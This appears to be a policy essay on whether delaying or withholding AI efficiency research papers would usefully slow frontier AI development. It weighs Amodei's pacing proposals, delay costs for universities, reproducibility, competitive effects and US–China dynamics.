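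Amodei published two lists of proposals for pacing AI in 2026, and neither includes a limit on publishing research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he also suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing itself.

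Amodei wants to stop some knowledge from spreading. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports stronger protection against model theft, measures against unauthorised distillation, and chip controls aimed at China. These measures protect finished models and would not stop a university from posting a paper on a new optimizer. The blogger Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated banning models with public parameters.

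Limits on papers would do little to reduce the danger the signers describe, in which AI systems inside the companies do the research. Part of Amodei's strategy also depends on publication, since in the November essay he expects other companies to adopt safety innovations "once published". A broad limit on efficiency papers could delay some of these innovations, such as a form of adversarial training that needs less compute.

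### The price of a six-month delay

The basic argument for openness is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, but a delay costs any one research group little. Suppose a group spends $30,000 a year on computing, enough for ten training runs of the largest size in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. A method that is 1.25 times as efficient would cut the cost of the same work by 20 per cent. If a reviewer delays the method for six months, the group loses $3,000, or one training run, and a thousand such groups lose $3 million.

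A frontier developer that spends $1 billion on training in those six months would lose $200 million if it did not already have the method. Nearly all the financial loss would then fall on the company the reviewer wants to slow. If the developer already had the method, it would lose nothing, and the thousand groups would still lose their $3 million.

The missing run matters more to groups with less money. A university in a poorer country may pay about the same dollar price per hour for a rented chip as a rich university does, but from a much smaller budget. Methods that save inference compute can matter even more there. If the hypothetical 4-bit paper came out on time, a school with old phones and an unreliable internet connection could run a model that it otherwise couldn't use.

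Restrictions on chips could increase this cost. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promoting remote access to large data centres instead. Universities would then rent more of their computing power, partly from companies such as Google that also develop frontier models. A policy that also restricted cheaper training methods would deny universities a way to reduce their bills.

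The effect on energy use is harder to estimate. At the rate used above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million H100 hours. Assuming one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, it would consume about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and a 1.25-fold efficiency gain would save about 14. But the developer saves this electricity only if it trains the same model as before. If it uses the gain to train a better model, the frontier advances and no electricity is saved. Supporters of openness therefore can't promise the full energy saving if they also assume that developers will put every gain into better models.

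Scher and colleagues would ban research on more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that used less electricity would be easier to hide.

### Fewer people checking the results

*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that governments need AI research that other scientists can check. It doesn't discuss withholding efficiency papers, but its examples show what can go wrong without such checks. In 2010 two economists published a paper linking high public debt to low growth, and governments used it to support spending cuts. Other researchers later found errors in the calculations, and the corrected data did not show the claimed trend. In psychology, a project that repeated 100 studies confirmed only 36 per cent of them.

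Efficiency claims need the same checks. Wen and colleagues could test the claims made for new optimizers because the methods were public. If a panel had restricted one of these papers because of an exaggerated gain, fewer people could have found the mistake, and the panel would have kept a method of little value secret.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also want researchers to register their hypotheses and experiments publicly before they begin, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. Registering work on an efficiency method might reveal the idea months before the paper does. Authors could avoid this with a confidential deposit like the one suggested for preprints.

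Selective review would also distort the published record. If a panel approved methods whose gains shrink in larger models and withheld those whose gains grow, readers would conclude that algorithms were improving more slowly than they were. A government that relied on those papers to set a compute limit would set it too high, so the review would undermine the controls it was meant to protect. To avoid this, the panel could tell the government in confidence how large the withheld gains were, much as Scher and colleagues' draft would give an international body access to controlled research.

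Secrecy already makes it harder for outsiders to examine AI companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. When a method is published, independent researchers can study how models that use it work without access to the companies, either by building a small model with the method or by downloading an open one.

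### When withholding papers widens the lead

If the largest developers already hold similar methods privately, keeping a university paper secret hurts only their smaller competitors. Suppose the leading developer uses its compute three times as efficiently as a small one, and a university finds a new method. The table shows the leader's advantage after everyone who could benefit from the paper has adopted the method.

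| Situation | Leader's gain | Small developer's gain | Advantage if published | Advantage if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader already has the method | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither has it, and it helps both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither has it, and it works best at scale | 2 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |

If the leader already has an equivalent method, the small developer would have learned the method from the paper, and nobody else publishes it soon, withholding the paper preserves more of the leader's advantage than publishing it would. If the leader lacks the method and would gain more from it than others would, withholding the paper keeps the lead from growing. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress contributed more than private advantages to the best models. This suggests that leaders do not already have every useful method, but it does not show how many university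 papers would be new to them.

The effect on competition therefore depends on how accurate the review is. The quick screen described earlier flagged 508 papers, of which only 8 were important. If the leaders already had most of the methods in the other 500, holding back all 508 would mainly protect their position. Restricting only papers with good evidence of a scale-dependent gain would harm competition much less.

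Someone who wants to protect compute limits would choose differently. Barnett and Scher suggest that rogue developers may fall behind if years of private research widen the gap between public knowledge and the best methods. They see that gap as a possible safety benefit, though a university would see a loss. If a method had a gain of 1.5 in small training runs and none in large ones, a reviewer concerned with frontier acceleration would approve it for publication at once, but one concerned with hidden clusters might withhold it. An organisation would have to decide which risk it was reviewing for before writing its criteria.

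Large developers also have an interest in how governments understand these risks. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams warn that when companies know much more than officials, they can steer regulation in their favour. Frontier developers could influence a review panel in the same way if it relied on them to identify dangerous papers.

Critics see a similar motive behind the calls to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Infobae notes that his company is reportedly seeking a $2 trillion valuation when it goes public. This gives smaller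 developers good reason to ask for rules that also bind the leading ones, though it doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power far more. If a company built a superintelligent system it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That reply supports an agreement that stops frontier training, but not a review that restricts university papers while the companies carry on.

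### One country, one university

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. They think even a joint US–Chinese halt would last only a couple of years without worldwide enforcement, because the next country would catch up.

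Withholding papers would hurt American competitiveness less than halting development would. If American universities withheld a method, neither American nor Chinese developers would learn it from them, and both could still use methods that Chinese researchers published. The review alone would not make American companies fall behind, although American researchers might lose credit to foreign groups that published the same ideas first. As thezvi relates, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to allow for reasonable precautions.

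The benefit is small too. Suppose papers from all the institutions under review supply a fifth of the frontier's total progress, and every paper waits six months. Developers would receive that fifth six months late and the rest on time, so they would reach any given level about

0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months

later than otherwise. The delay would not grow from year to year, because after the first six months papers would appear at the usual rate. If the review covered only half of these papers because other countries did not take part, the delay would be 0.6 months. One university that supplied a thousandth of the progress would slow the frontier by about four hours.

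A rare important paper could matter far more than these averages suggest. The averages also rest on the assumption that researchers can keep working without the withheld results. If each paper in a series of four depended on reading the one before, and each was held for six months, the fourth would appear two years late. But rediscovery would shorten every delay, and groups that shared drafts would not have to wait for publication.

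Amodei gives the best argument that even limited extra time has value. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve safety. But under the assumptions above, the embargo would have to last five years to gain a single year, and many of the methods would probably be public by then.

He also thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By that reasoning, a month of delay is useful only if someone has safety work to do during it. A company that delays its own model knows how much time it has gained and can plan tests for that time. If a university paper were confidentially embargoed, the people who test models would not know they had an extra month.
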